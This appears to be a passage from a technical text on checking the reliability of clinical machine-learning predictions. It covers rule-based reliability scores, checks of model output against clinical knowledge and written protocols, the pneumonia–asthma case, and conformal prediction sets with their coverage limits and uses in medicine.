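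1. Turn each risk factor into a simple rule. For age, the developer takes the average age of the patients who died and of those who survived, and puts the cut-off halfway between them, at 67. The rule predicts death for anyone aged 67 or over and survival for anyone younger.
2. Train a separate classifier for each rule. A rule this crude is often wrong, so the classifier uses all six risk factors to estimate the probability that the rule is right for this particular patient.
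3. Combine the rules. Each rule that predicts death adds its probability of being right to a score, and each rule that predicts survival subtracts it. A logistic regression converts the average into a risk of death.

The reliability estimate uses the same probabilities:

reliability = |A_death − A_survival|

A_death is the average probability of being right among the rules that predict death for this patient, and A_survival is the same average among the rules that predict survival. Reliability is high when one side is probably right and the other probably wrong. These are the figures for one real patient:

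| Risk factor | Rule predicts death if | Patient | Prediction | Probability that the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | STEMI (the type of heart attack with ST elevation) | STEMI | Death | 87% |
| Age | 67 or over | 72 | Death | 75% |
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 135 mmHg | 155 | Survival | 11% |
| Heart rate | 83 or more | 99 | Death | 91% |
| Killip class (severity of heart failure) | II to IV | I | Survival | 59% |
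| Previous stroke or mini-stroke | Yes | Yes | Death | 80% |

The averages are 83% for death and 35% for survival, so the reliability is the difference, 48%. Valente and colleagues give 72%, probably by mistake, because 72% is this patient's score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The predicted risk of death is 39%. The reliability formula is undefined when all six rules predict the same outcome, so a developer has to decide how to handle those patients.

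The team split the data at random 1,000 times, training the model on 80% of the patients and testing it on the rest each time. The model's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary logistic regression and 0.79 for GRACE. Misclassification fell as reliability rose. Every prediction with a reliability of 90% or more was correct, but fewer than 1% of patients had predictions that reliable. About 12% of patients had predictions with a reliability of at least 70%, and Valente and colleagues conclude that for these patients "physicians may trust the algorithm output almost blindly". For more than half of the patients, reliability was below 30%.

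That conclusion is too strong. The team classed anyone with a risk of 7% or more as high risk and counted the classification as wrong if the patient survived. If the model is well calibrated, 61 of every 100 patients with a 39% risk will survive, and all 61 will count as errors. The low error rate at high reliability must therefore come mostly from patients classed as low risk, nearly all of whom survive. The team also had only 55 deaths to learn from and did not test the method at another hospital.

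### How much of the method is clinical knowledge

The team used clinical knowledge mainly to choose the risk factors. They started with 28 variables and kept six that were clearly associated with death and appeared in at least one of four established risk scores. They derived everything else from the data, including each rule's direction, cut-off and probability of being right. The directions agree with the established scores, but the cut-offs are not clinical thresholds. For example, a systolic pressure of 125 is normal, but the rule counts it towards a prediction of death because it is below the midpoint of 135.

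The reliability estimate also adds less to the predicted risk than it appears to. A rule that predicts death is right exactly when the patient dies, and all six classifiers use the same six risk factors. Perfect classifiers would therefore give every rule that predicts death the same probability of being right, p, which is the patient's probability of death. Every rule that predicts survival would get 1 − p. The reliability would then be |2p − 1|, which depends only on the risk.

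The team trained the classifiers on a sample with only 1.5 survivors for every death, so p is higher than the real risk. A p of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 7%, which is also the team's threshold for high risk. If the classifiers were perfect, the reliability would only measure how far a patient's risk is from that threshold.

Real classifiers are imperfect and contradict each other. In the table, the heart rate rule predicts that the patient will die and has a 91% chance of being right, while the Killip rule predicts that the patient will live and has a 59% chance of being right. This disagreement lowers the reliability, much as a wide spread of predictions does in an ensemble. It is useful information, but it comes from the data, not from clinicians.

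### A low predicted risk for a patient in shock

The rules can also check a different model's prediction. Suppose an 84-year-old woman has a heart attack without ST elevation. Her systolic pressure is 80, her heart rate is 115, she is in cardiogenic shock (Killip class IV), and she has never had a stroke. The hospital's risk model gives her a 2% risk of death.

Four of the six rules predict death. Suppose their probabilities of being right are 80%, 85%, 80% and 95%, an average of 85%. The diagnosis and stroke rules predict survival, and suppose their probabilities are 20% and 30%, an average of 25%. The average for death is then 60 percentage points higher than the average for survival.

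The formula drops the sign of this difference because it was designed to rate the method's own prediction. A developer who wants to check another model has to keep the sign. Without it, the software would report a reliability of 60% next to a risk of 2%, even though the rules contradict that risk. A useful flag would show that the model predicts low risk but the patient's age, blood pressure, heart rate and Killip class suggest high risk. The doctor can then check whether the software received the right blood pressure. If it did, she should treat the patient as someone in shock, whatever the model predicts.

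Models can fail this way because they learn from few such patients. Only 10 of the 1,111 Portuguese patients were in Killip class IV (cardiogenic shock), and four of them died. The classifiers that rate the rules also learned about shock from only these ten patients, so a rule written by cardiologists, such as "never class a patient in shock as low risk", would be a safer check.

The problem extends beyond small datasets from one country. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that predict death in hospital respond when a patient's condition becomes critical. They report in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* that most could not recognise critical events. According to Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025), some models trained only on patient data missed about 66% of injuries that could lead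 to death.

### Relations that should go only one way

Some clinical knowledge describes a monotonic relation, one that never changes direction. For example, a more advanced cancer should not raise a patient's predicted chance of survival if everything else stays the same.

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) looked for violations of clinical knowledge in a model of ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. They surveyed five clinicians and, after discussing the answers with a specialist, listed nine factors that should only lower survival. These included age, other illnesses, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a protein measured in the blood.

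To check one factor, the team set it to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predicted survival and repeated this for each possible value. Average predicted survival should never rise as the factor gets worse. It did rise for tumour stage, PSA and one measure of how abnormal the cancer cells were, even though the model was trained on 68,345 patients. Some of these rises occurred in ranges where data were plentiful.

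This tests the model as a whole, and an average can hide violations that affect only some patients. A developer can run the same check on one patient by changing only that patient's stage. If predicted survival is 70% at the patient's actual stage and 74% at the next more advanced stage, the model's output is implausible for this patient and the prediction should be flagged.

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could tell this kind of model from a corrected model, which was forced to respect the nine relations. For this test, they trained both kinds on only 400 patients. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients. For each patient, the clinicians saw a bar chart from each model showing the factors that had most influenced its prediction, and chose the prediction they thought was better. They chose the corrected model 47.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. They were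 more likely to choose it when the two charts differed more, but their average confidence was only about 2.6 out of 5.

The clinicians received no warning when a prediction contradicted clinical knowledge, and they made no treatment decisions, so the experiment does not show whether such warnings would improve care. It does suggest that a hospital should not expect clinicians to find these contradictions themselves by reading an explanation of the prediction.

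### Disagreement with a written protocol

A hospital can also compare a prediction with the protocol its staff already follow. Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, did this with a neural network that predicted diabetes within five years, using the records of 768 Pima women in the United States. They took two rules from earlier research based on public health guidelines:

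- A woman with a body mass index of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126 will have diabetes.
- A woman with a body mass index of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100 will not.

The software compared each of the network's predictions with the rules and discarded those that contradicted them. It could instead have flagged them or lowered their confidence. The check removed 5.5% of predictions, and accuracy on the rest was 77.9%, compared with 76.7% on all predictions. The share of diabetes cases that the network found rose from 60% to 65%.

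However, for accuracy to rise by only that much, about 56% of the discarded predictions must have been right. Predictions that didn't conflict with the rules were right 78% of the time, so a conflict was a good reason to take a second look. But the rules were right in only about 44% of the conflicts, which is too few to justify following the rule instead.

The rules applied to 35% of the women, so they could not be used to check predictions for the other 65%. They gave the right answer for 26% of all the women, which means they were wrong in about a quarter of the cases they covered. One likely reason is that 126 is the usual diagnostic cut-off for fasting glucose, while this dataset records glucose two hours after a sugary drink, when it is normally higher. Sirocchi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol was neither the latest nor the most complete, and that they chose it because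 someone had already turned it into logical rules. Anyone who builds such a check has to test the rules as carefully as the model.

In a related paper, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, propose a way to compare a whole model with a protocol:

relative accuracy = patients that both the protocol and the model get right ÷ patients that the protocol gets right

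The network's relative accuracy was 0.90, so if the hospital replaced the protocol with the network, the network would misclassify one in ten of the patients whom the protocol had classified correctly. Overall accuracy does not reveal these new errors, which a hospital may find especially hard to defend.

### Checking a prediction or constraining the model

Developers can use the same knowledge after the model has made a prediction or while they are training it.

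| Knowledge | Check on one prediction | Constraint during training |
|---|---|---|
| A higher stage should not raise survival | Raise the patient's stage and see whether predicted survival goes up | Allow only models in which survival never rises with stage |
| A written protocol | Compare the prediction with the protocol's answer | Penalise errors more heavily for patients the protocol gets right |

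A check against clinical knowledge produces a reliability flag for a particular patient's prediction without changing the model. Building that knowledge into the model as a constraint can change every patient's prediction and produces no flag. A model constrained to follow a monotonic relation will always pass a check for that relation, so passing is no longer evidence that a prediction is reliable.

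Constraints don't have to reduce accuracy. In the prostate cancer study, the AUROC was 0.77 with and without them. The constraints improved performance when the team trained on only 100 or 200 patients, and made no difference with larger samples. When the team reversed the constraints, so that predicted survival could only rise with stage and the other eight factors, the model did worse at every sample size.

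For the diabetes network, the team weighted errors 2.5 times as heavily for patients whom the protocol classified correctly. Relative accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.97, while overall accuracy hardly changed. A much heavier penalty reduced overall accuracy below that of the original network.

### Pneumonia and asthma

A well-known case from the 1990s shows which checks can find an error built into the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

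The pattern was real. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing problems and seek help sooner. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made their risk low.

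The checks based on training data would probably have missed this error. Bootstrap models would all have learned the same pattern. Density and local fit checks would have rated the prediction for a typical patient with asthma as reliable, because the data included similar patients and the model was usually right that they would survive. Testing the model on new patients would not have exposed the error either, as long as hospitals kept sending people with asthma to intensive care.

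If asthma had been one of the risk factors, the method of Valente and colleagues would not have caught the misleading link between asthma and survival. Asthma was less common among the patients who died, so the first step would have produced a rule that asthma predicts survival, and the second step would have found that this rule was usually right. The only protection would have been the initial selection of risk factors, which would have left asthma out if no established risk score included it.

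A monotonic check based on clinicians' knowledge would have caught the error. The developer changes "asthma" from no to yes for a patient and sees whether the predicted risk falls. This also works for a neural network that nobody can interpret. A written protocol would have caught the error only if it had a rule about asthma.

These checks still depend on someone listing the right relation in advance. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but it worried that it could not find out what else the networks had learned, such as whether they also predicted a falsely low risk for pregnant women.

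Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.86, slightly higher than logistic regression's. The model shows the effect of each risk factor as a separate graph, and the graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers had not noticed in the original project. The team suspected that earlier or more intensive treatment explained these lower risks too.

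An expert can correct such a model by removing the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is less safe, because the model may recover part of the effect from a related factor such as wheezing. Neither repair shows how high the risk would be without intensive care, because the data contain little evidence about it. The new value has to come from clinical judgement or another study.

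Whether the original prediction counts as wrong depends on its use. In the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone, however, needs to know what would happen without that care.

### When clinicians are wrong

Knowledge checks can suppress true findings that clinicians do not know about yet. If every prediction has to agree with current beliefs, clinicians can never use the model to correct those beliefs.

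This is a realistic concern. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) compared clinicians' rankings of risk for groups of intensive care patients with their actual death rates. The clinicians appeared to overestimate the danger of old age. In the data, being over 80 did not by itself raise the risk of death if the patient's body was otherwise working reasonably well. A constraint that forced risk to rise with age could have hidden this finding. The diabetes example supports the same concern, since the check discarded more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

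But some disagreements in the same comparison had another cause. One led the researchers to discover that the model left out whether the patient was on a breathing tube, a hidden confounder that distorted the apparent risk. A developer who trusted the data and concluded that clinicians had simply misjudged the risk would have been wrong. A large disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish who is right.

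Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model should be corrected to match clinical knowledge. In the prostate cancer study, reversing the constraints lowered accuracy, which is good evidence that the clinicians' beliefs matched the data. Correcting the asthma error would also lower accuracy on patients who had received the usual care, but the correction is necessary if the model will be used to decide who gets that care. Someone has to find out how the patients were treated and whether the new use of the model would change their treatment.

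The objection therefore applies strongly to constraints and to discarding predictions automatically, but much less to flags. A flag keeps the model's prediction available, and a hospital can record the conflicts and investigate any that recur. Meanwhile, clinicians still have to decide what to do for each patient, and one mistake may be much more harmful than the other. When the model predicts that a patient with asthma and pneumonia is at low risk, admitting her unnecessarily wastes a hospital bed, but wrongly sending her home could kill her.

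## Building prediction sets with conformal prediction

A knowledge check finds only the errors someone thought to look for, and it doesn't estimate how often the remaining predictions will be wrong. In conformal prediction, the hospital chooses an error rate, and the method replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, which lists every answer it cannot rule out for that patient. If the hospital chooses a 10% error rate, or 90% coverage, about 90% of patients should get a set that contains the true answer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) traces the method to the research group of Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vovk in the 1990s. The method works with any model that scores the possible answers, and the hospital doesn't have to retrain the model or know how it works.

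### The recipe

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it for any kind of data. For a clinical model, the steps are:

1. Set aside a group of calibration patients whose outcomes the hospital knows and whose data played no part in training the model.
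2. Score each of them as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Choose α, the share of errors to tolerate. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here n is the number of calibration patients, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, score every possible answer in the same way and keep each one that scores at or below the threshold.

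The term "calibration patients" can mislead, because these steps don't change the predicted risks. A model that overestimates risk will still do so afterwards.

Suppose a hospital has a sepsis model, 99 calibration patients with suspected infection and a target of 90%, so α is 0.1. A patient who had sepsis and a predicted risk of 80% scores 0.20. One who had sepsis and a predicted risk of 15% scores 0.85, because the model was badly wrong. The threshold is the score in position 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.75. New patients then get these sets:

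| Predicted risk of sepsis | Score for "sepsis" | Score for "no sepsis" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | No sepsis |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Sepsis, no sepsis |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | Sepsis |

For any patient with a predicted risk from 25% to 75%, the prediction set contains both answers. This works as a reliability flag, because it means the model cannot rule out either answer at this error rate.

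A set can also be empty. The two scores add up to 1, so a patient with a 50% risk scores 0.50 for each answer. If the model is accurate enough for the threshold to fall to 0.40, both scores exceed it and the set contains neither answer. The developer has to decide what the software will show in that case. A 2026 paper on lung cancer treatment, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, replaces every empty set with both answers, which is safe because adding answers cannot lower coverage.

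Conformal prediction also works when the outcome is a number, such as the length of a hospital stay. The score is then the distance between the predicted and actual values, divided by an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble. If the model predicts 6 days, the spread is 1 day and the threshold is 2.5, the interval for the patient's actual stay runs from 3.5 to 8.5 days. For a yes-or-no outcome, conformal prediction produces a set of answers, so a range around a risk, such as "8%, from 3% to 20%", has to come from the bootstrap or a similar method.

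### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit applies only if no two scores are equal. With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, the probability is between 90% and 91%.

The guarantee requires one assumption, exchangeability, which means that all orders of arrival are equally likely for the calibration patients and the new patient. Patients drawn at random from one population meet this condition.

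The proof supposes that the hospital already knows the new patient's true answer and adds its score to the 99 calibration scores. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold, which means it is in one of the first 90 positions. This has a probability of 90 out of 100. The recipe uses n + 1 instead of n because the new patient's score also takes up a position.

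This argument holds even for a poor model. If the model's probabilities were random noise, coverage would still be at least 90%, but most patients would have to get both answers to reach it. A hospital therefore learns little from knowing that a conformal system reached its target unless it also knows how many patients got a single answer.

The number of calibration patients limits how high the coverage target can be. For 99% coverage with 50 patients, the cutoff would be the 51st lowest of 50 scores, which does not exist, so the software has to keep every answer for every patient. A target of 90% requires at least 9 calibration patients, 99% requires 99, and 99.9% requires 999.

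### High coverage with every case missed

If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a system that always predicts "no sepsis" is right for the other 950. It has 95% coverage but misses every sepsis case.

Conformal prediction can meet its coverage target while giving every patient the same prediction set. Suppose about 5% of patients have sepsis and a model gives everyone a 5% risk. Calibration patients without sepsis then score 0.05, and those with sepsis score 0.95. At a 90% target, the threshold is 0.05, so every new patient's prediction set contains only "no sepsis". The guarantee still holds because it only concerns marginal coverage, the average over all patients.

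Real models show a milder version of the problem. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) applied conformal prediction to neural networks that sorted skin images into seven conditions. Overall coverage met the target because above-target coverage for ordinary moles, which are common and mostly harmless, offset below-target coverage for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

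### A separate threshold for each answer

Class-conditional conformal prediction, which medical papers often call Mondrian conformal prediction, fixes this by setting a separate threshold for each answer. The developer sorts the calibration patients by their true outcome and runs the procedure separately in each group. For a new patient, the software compares the score for "sepsis" with the "sepsis" threshold and the score for "no sepsis" with the "no sepsis" threshold. Coverage is then at least 90% both among patients who have sepsis and among those who do not.

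With 50 sepsis patients in the calibration group, the sepsis threshold is the 46th lowest of their scores. If that is 0.92, the software keeps "sepsis" for anyone with a risk of 8% or more. For the 950 patients without sepsis, the threshold is the 856th lowest score. If that is 0.12, the software keeps "no sepsis" for anyone with a risk of 12% or less. A patient with a 5% risk then gets only "no sepsis", one with 10% gets both answers, and one with 30% gets only "sepsis".

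The clinician may easily misread that last set. If coverage is exactly 90% in both groups, about 95 of the next 950 patients without sepsis will get a set containing only "sepsis". At most 45 of the 50 patients with sepsis will get the same set, so no more than 45 of 140 such sets, or 32%, will be right. Class-conditional coverage resembles sensitivity, but a clinician reading a prediction set needs something closer to the positive predictive value, which the coverage guarantee doesn't provide.

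### No guarantee for the individual patient

Coverage can still be uneven among patients with the same outcome or the same predicted risk. In the made-up hospital, 300 patients had a predicted risk of 10%, but 50 of them had advanced kidney disease and an actual risk of 40%. With a threshold of 0.75, all 300 get a prediction set containing only "no disease". That set is correct for 270 of the 300 patients (90%), but for only 30 of the 50 with kidney disease (60%).

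A hospital that knows about the problem can set a separate threshold for patients with kidney disease, or for each age band or ethnic group. Each group then needs its own calibration patients. A threshold for every combination of two sexes, five age bands and two possible answers makes 20 thresholds. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that it may be hard to find enough patients with rare conditions, and that a hospital with enough data to calibrate every group might do better to use it to improve the model.

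Individual coverage would be a much stronger property:

P(the set contains the true answer | this patient's data) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose that 30% of patients whose data exactly match one woman's have sepsis. "No sepsis" alone would be right for 70% of them and "sepsis" alone for 30%, so only a set with both answers reaches 90%. Safely leaving out "sepsis" would require evidence that fewer than 10% of patients with exactly her data have it. With several blood tests and vital signs among the predictors, probably no calibration patient has exactly her data. Other patients' outcomes are evidence about her only if similar patients have similar risks, which the conformal guarantee does not assume. Without that assumption, only a set with both answers is certain to cover her. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore state that individual coverage is impossible in the most general case. Developers can get closer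 to it by adding assumptions, but the result then depends on whether those assumptions are true.

Medical papers are often unclear about this limit. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, describes several misreadings, starting with the belief that the method provides individualised uncertainty. Her example is a *Nature Medicine* commentary that presented conformal prediction as a tool for "personalized measures of uncertainty". She explains that people mistake a set built from a patient's data for one with guaranteed coverage among patients who have those data.

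Similar wording still appears in the title of a 2025 paper on multiple sclerosis, *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a paper on skin lesions from the same year, correctly describes the guarantee as marginal but then adds that each individual gets an uncertainty bound useful for personalised medicine. Bellotti and Zhao, who are specialists, make a similar mistake when they conclude that John Smith, an example patient whose 95% prediction set contains diseases B and D, has one of the two with 95% probability. The 95% is the share of all patients whose sets contain the true disease, and the share among patients like John Smith could be 70% or 99%.

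The next misreading Hullman describes concerns the score. The usual score depends on a patient's characteristics only through the model's predicted risk, so it can't be relied on to detect unfamiliar patients. Some papers nevertheless describe it as a measure of how strange a patient is. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022), for example, says that a prediction will be reliable when the patient is similar to the training patients. Suppose a model trained on people over 40 gives a 19-year-old with chest pain a 2% risk of a heart attack. "No heart attack" scores 0.02 and is the only answer in the set, even though the 2% is in doubt because the model wasn't trained on anyone her age.

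Developers can use conformal methods to find unfamiliar patients, but they need a different score that measures how unusual the patient's data are and ignores the possible answers. Angelopoulos and Bates show that setting the threshold in the same way limits the share of ordinary patients wrongly flagged, for example to 5%. It does not limit how many unfamiliar patients the software misses. The sepsis system COMPOSER uses a similar conformal check.

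Hullman also criticises sceptics who dismiss conformal prediction because of the limits of its simplest version. Her objection is fair where a hospital has enough data to set a separate threshold for each class or patient group. But even these thresholds do not guarantee coverage for an individual patient.

### How many calibration patients are enough

The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over calibration groups as well as over new patients. If many hospitals each drew their own random group of 20 patients and calculated a threshold, their average coverage would be at least 90%, but some hospitals' coverage would be well below that. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the same threshold for years may have low coverage throughout that time.

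*A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a threshold's coverage falls short of its target. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 small images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types. They calibrated it many times at a 90% target, each time with a new set of 10, 50 or 200 images, and checked each threshold's coverage on a large separate set. With 10 calibration images, average coverage was above 90%, as the theory guarantees, but 19% of the thresholds gave less than 85% coverage. This shortfall disappeared only with 200 images.

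The result does not depend on colon images. When the scores have no ties, the coverage that a hospital achieves with one calibration group follows a known distribution:

achieved coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

The brackets here mean rounding down. For 10 patients and a 90% target, the formula gives a 20% chance of coverage below 85%, almost exactly what Kladny and colleagues found. These are the figures for larger groups at the same target:

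| Calibration patients | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Beta(19, 2) | 6 points | 18% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 3 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 1 point | Almost none |

Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 enough for most purposes, since coverage will then usually be between 88% and 92%.

In class-conditional prediction, the certainty of each class's threshold depends on how many calibration patients are in that class. The sickest patients are usually the smallest class, so their threshold is usually the least certain. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a calibration group of 1,000 contains about 50 with sepsis, and coverage among sepsis patients has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A hospital would need roughly 20,000 calibration patients to have 1,000 with sepsis.

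Many clinical datasets are too small to spare any patients for calibration. In the lung cancer paper, the team left out one patient at a time, refitted the model on the others and scored the patient left out. This uses more of the data, but each score comes from a slightly different model, so the simple ranking proof no longer applies directly. The team also set the target at 80%, because at 90% or 95% many more patients' sets would have contained both answers. One in five sets could then be wrong, which may be too many for a decision about cancer treatment.

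### New hospitals and changing patients

Exchangeability fails when new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images from the same clinics. Coverage met the target on other images from those clinics but fell below it on images from two new ones. Coverage recovered when the team recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new clinics. A hospital can recalibrate in the same way, but it needs that many correctly labelled cases of its own before it can rely on the prediction sets.

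Coverage can also fail when only the mix of diagnoses changes. The same team took images from the original clinics, altered the proportion with tumours and again found that coverage missed the target. In the sepsis example, a system that always answers "no sepsis" has 95% coverage when 5% of patients have sepsis, but only 85% when 15% do. Class-conditional thresholds avoid this problem because their coverage holds whatever the share of each diagnosis, as long as new patients with sepsis resemble earlier patients with sepsis.

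Exchangeability allows patients' data to be related to one another, which independence would not, but it requires every patient, whether in the calibration set or new, to have the same distribution of data and outcomes. A developer who expects a shift between calibration and new patients therefore has to correct for it. The 2026 paper *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* wrongly describes exchangeability as loose enough to permit some kinds of shift.

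One correction gives more weight to the calibration patients who most resemble the new population. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but used in a service where 95% of patients are adults. Each adult's score then gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each infant's gets 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The threshold comes from the weighted scores. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and patients with the same data still have the same risk as before. It does not help if a new treatment or a new definition of sepsis has changed that risk.

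When a population changes slowly, developers can give recent patients more weight or drop the oldest ones. The threshold is then based on fewer patients, which makes coverage less predictable. Hullman notes that every such correction requires some knowledge of the shift, and that papers that suggest otherwise are misleading.

Corrections for distribution shift can also fail in practice. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) describes a model that sorts pancreatic cancers into two molecular types. The team tested four conformal methods on patients from a different cohort, with a target coverage of 95%. Three methods covered about 85% of patients and the fourth covered 78%. Weighting for the shift made no difference to the class-conditional method, which covered 84.7% with and without it.

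### Two possible answers or many

Mehrtens and colleagues argue that conformal prediction has limited value when a task has few possible answers. With two answers, a nonempty prediction set can only be "yes", "no" or both, and a clinician may learn nothing new from a set containing both. When the team grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most prediction sets contained conditions from both groups, so they gave no guidance on treatment.

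The coverage rate doesn't reveal how often this happens, or how far a clinician can trust a single answer. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways for a yes-or-no system to reach 90% coverage:

| | Both answers | One correct answer | One wrong answer | Share of single answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| System B | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

System B is an extreme case, but it satisfies the guarantee. In the skin experiment, single-answer sets did have higher coverage than the target, because the network could recognise easy images. A hospital could have selected the same kind of images from the predicted probabilities. A hospital that wants at most 5% of its unflagged predictions to be wrong needs a method that controls that error rate directly.

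The method is better suited to tasks with many possible answers, because a short list can narrow the choice without settling it. Doctors already work with such lists when they make a differential diagnosis. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* (2025) describes a system that lists candidate causes of an inherited eye disease.

The choice of score affects who gets a longer list. Suppose a model gives a patient with abdominal pain a 50% probability of appendicitis, 30% of gallstones, 12% of an ulcer and 8% of something else. With the usual score and a threshold of 0.75, the software keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%, which is the first two. An alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds diagnoses from most to least probable until their total reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the list also includes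 the ulcer, because the first two diagnoses total only 80%. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the usual score gives the shortest lists on average but tends to cover difficult groups of patients too rarely and easy ones too often. The adaptive score reduces that imbalance but produces longer lists.

A prediction set can contain the true class and still be a poor guide for clinicians. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. It tested three conformal methods on three neural networks. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included classes that the experts considered unlikely. A clinician who took every class in a set seriously might order tests for conditions that no expert would suspect.

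### Medical uses so far

When Vazquez and Facelli searched the literature in April 2021, they found only 14 papers that applied conformal prediction to clinical problems, excluding drug discovery and most image analysis. In the largest study whose patient numbers they give, a model sorted 6,387 people with severe abdominal pain into nine conditions. The next largest covered 2,312 people with coronary stents and 1,121 people at risk of stroke, of whom 130 had a stroke or related event. The studies used many versions of the method on different data, so Vazquez and Facelli could not tell which worked best. They also found that most teams had worked with little or no input from practising clinicians. The team behind the abdominal pain study, for instance, did not test its output in a clinic.

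A later review, *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025), found only a few conformal models in genomic medicine and more activity in medical imaging and drug discovery. It warns that hidden shifts in the data frequently break the coverage guarantee and that predictions need careful examination before use in clinical decisions. The fatty liver paper likewise notes that conformal prediction remains rare in risk models that use ordinary patient records.

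One of the most detailed tests of conformal prediction comes from prostate pathology. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) used 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men to train and calibrate a system that detects and grades cancer. They set separate thresholds for benign tissue and cancer, with a target confidence level of 99.9%, and tested the system on 794 biopsies from other men in the same screening trial.

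| | Model alone | With prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct single answers | 780 (98%) | 618 (78%) |
| Wrong answers | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Both answers, flagged for a pathologist | None | 175 (22%) |

The fall from 14 errors to one depends on a person reading the 175 flagged biopsies correctly. The model alone was wrong on at most 14 of those, so at least 92% of the flags fell on biopsies it had classified correctly. Olsson and colleagues estimated the combined system's accuracy by assuming an expert would read the flagged biopsies, and did not test it prospectively.

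The 99.9% figure is also stronger than the data allow. The team calibrated on 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, but the procedure needs 999 of each to rule out any answer at that level. Since the system did give single answers, the team must have calculated the rankings slightly differently. Unless the system always keeps both answers, those sample sizes can support a guarantee of at most about 99.8% for benign tissue and 99.7% for cancer. The only error was one missed cancer among 354, or 0.3%, which fits the 99.7% figure, although a single case proves little.

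Grading the cancers was harder. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model alone gave the wrong grade in 33% of cases. When the prediction sets were built to contain the correct grade 80% of the time, 37% of the cancers got a single, correct grade and 43% got a set of more than one grade. On a separate set of 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the prediction sets included 83% of the specialists' individual grades, and those with more than one grade typically had two. Pathologists often disagree about these grades, so two neighbouring grades may describe a case more accurately than either one alone.

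The guarantee failed on images from a different scanner and on biopsies from two other laboratories, where errors exceeded the chosen rate. Olsson and colleagues showed that a statistical test could detect the change after 49 biopsies from the new scanner, and after 10 and 12 from the two laboratories. A hospital could use such a test to decide when to recalibrate, but the test compares groups of biopsies, so it cannot detect the change from the first patient's slide alone.

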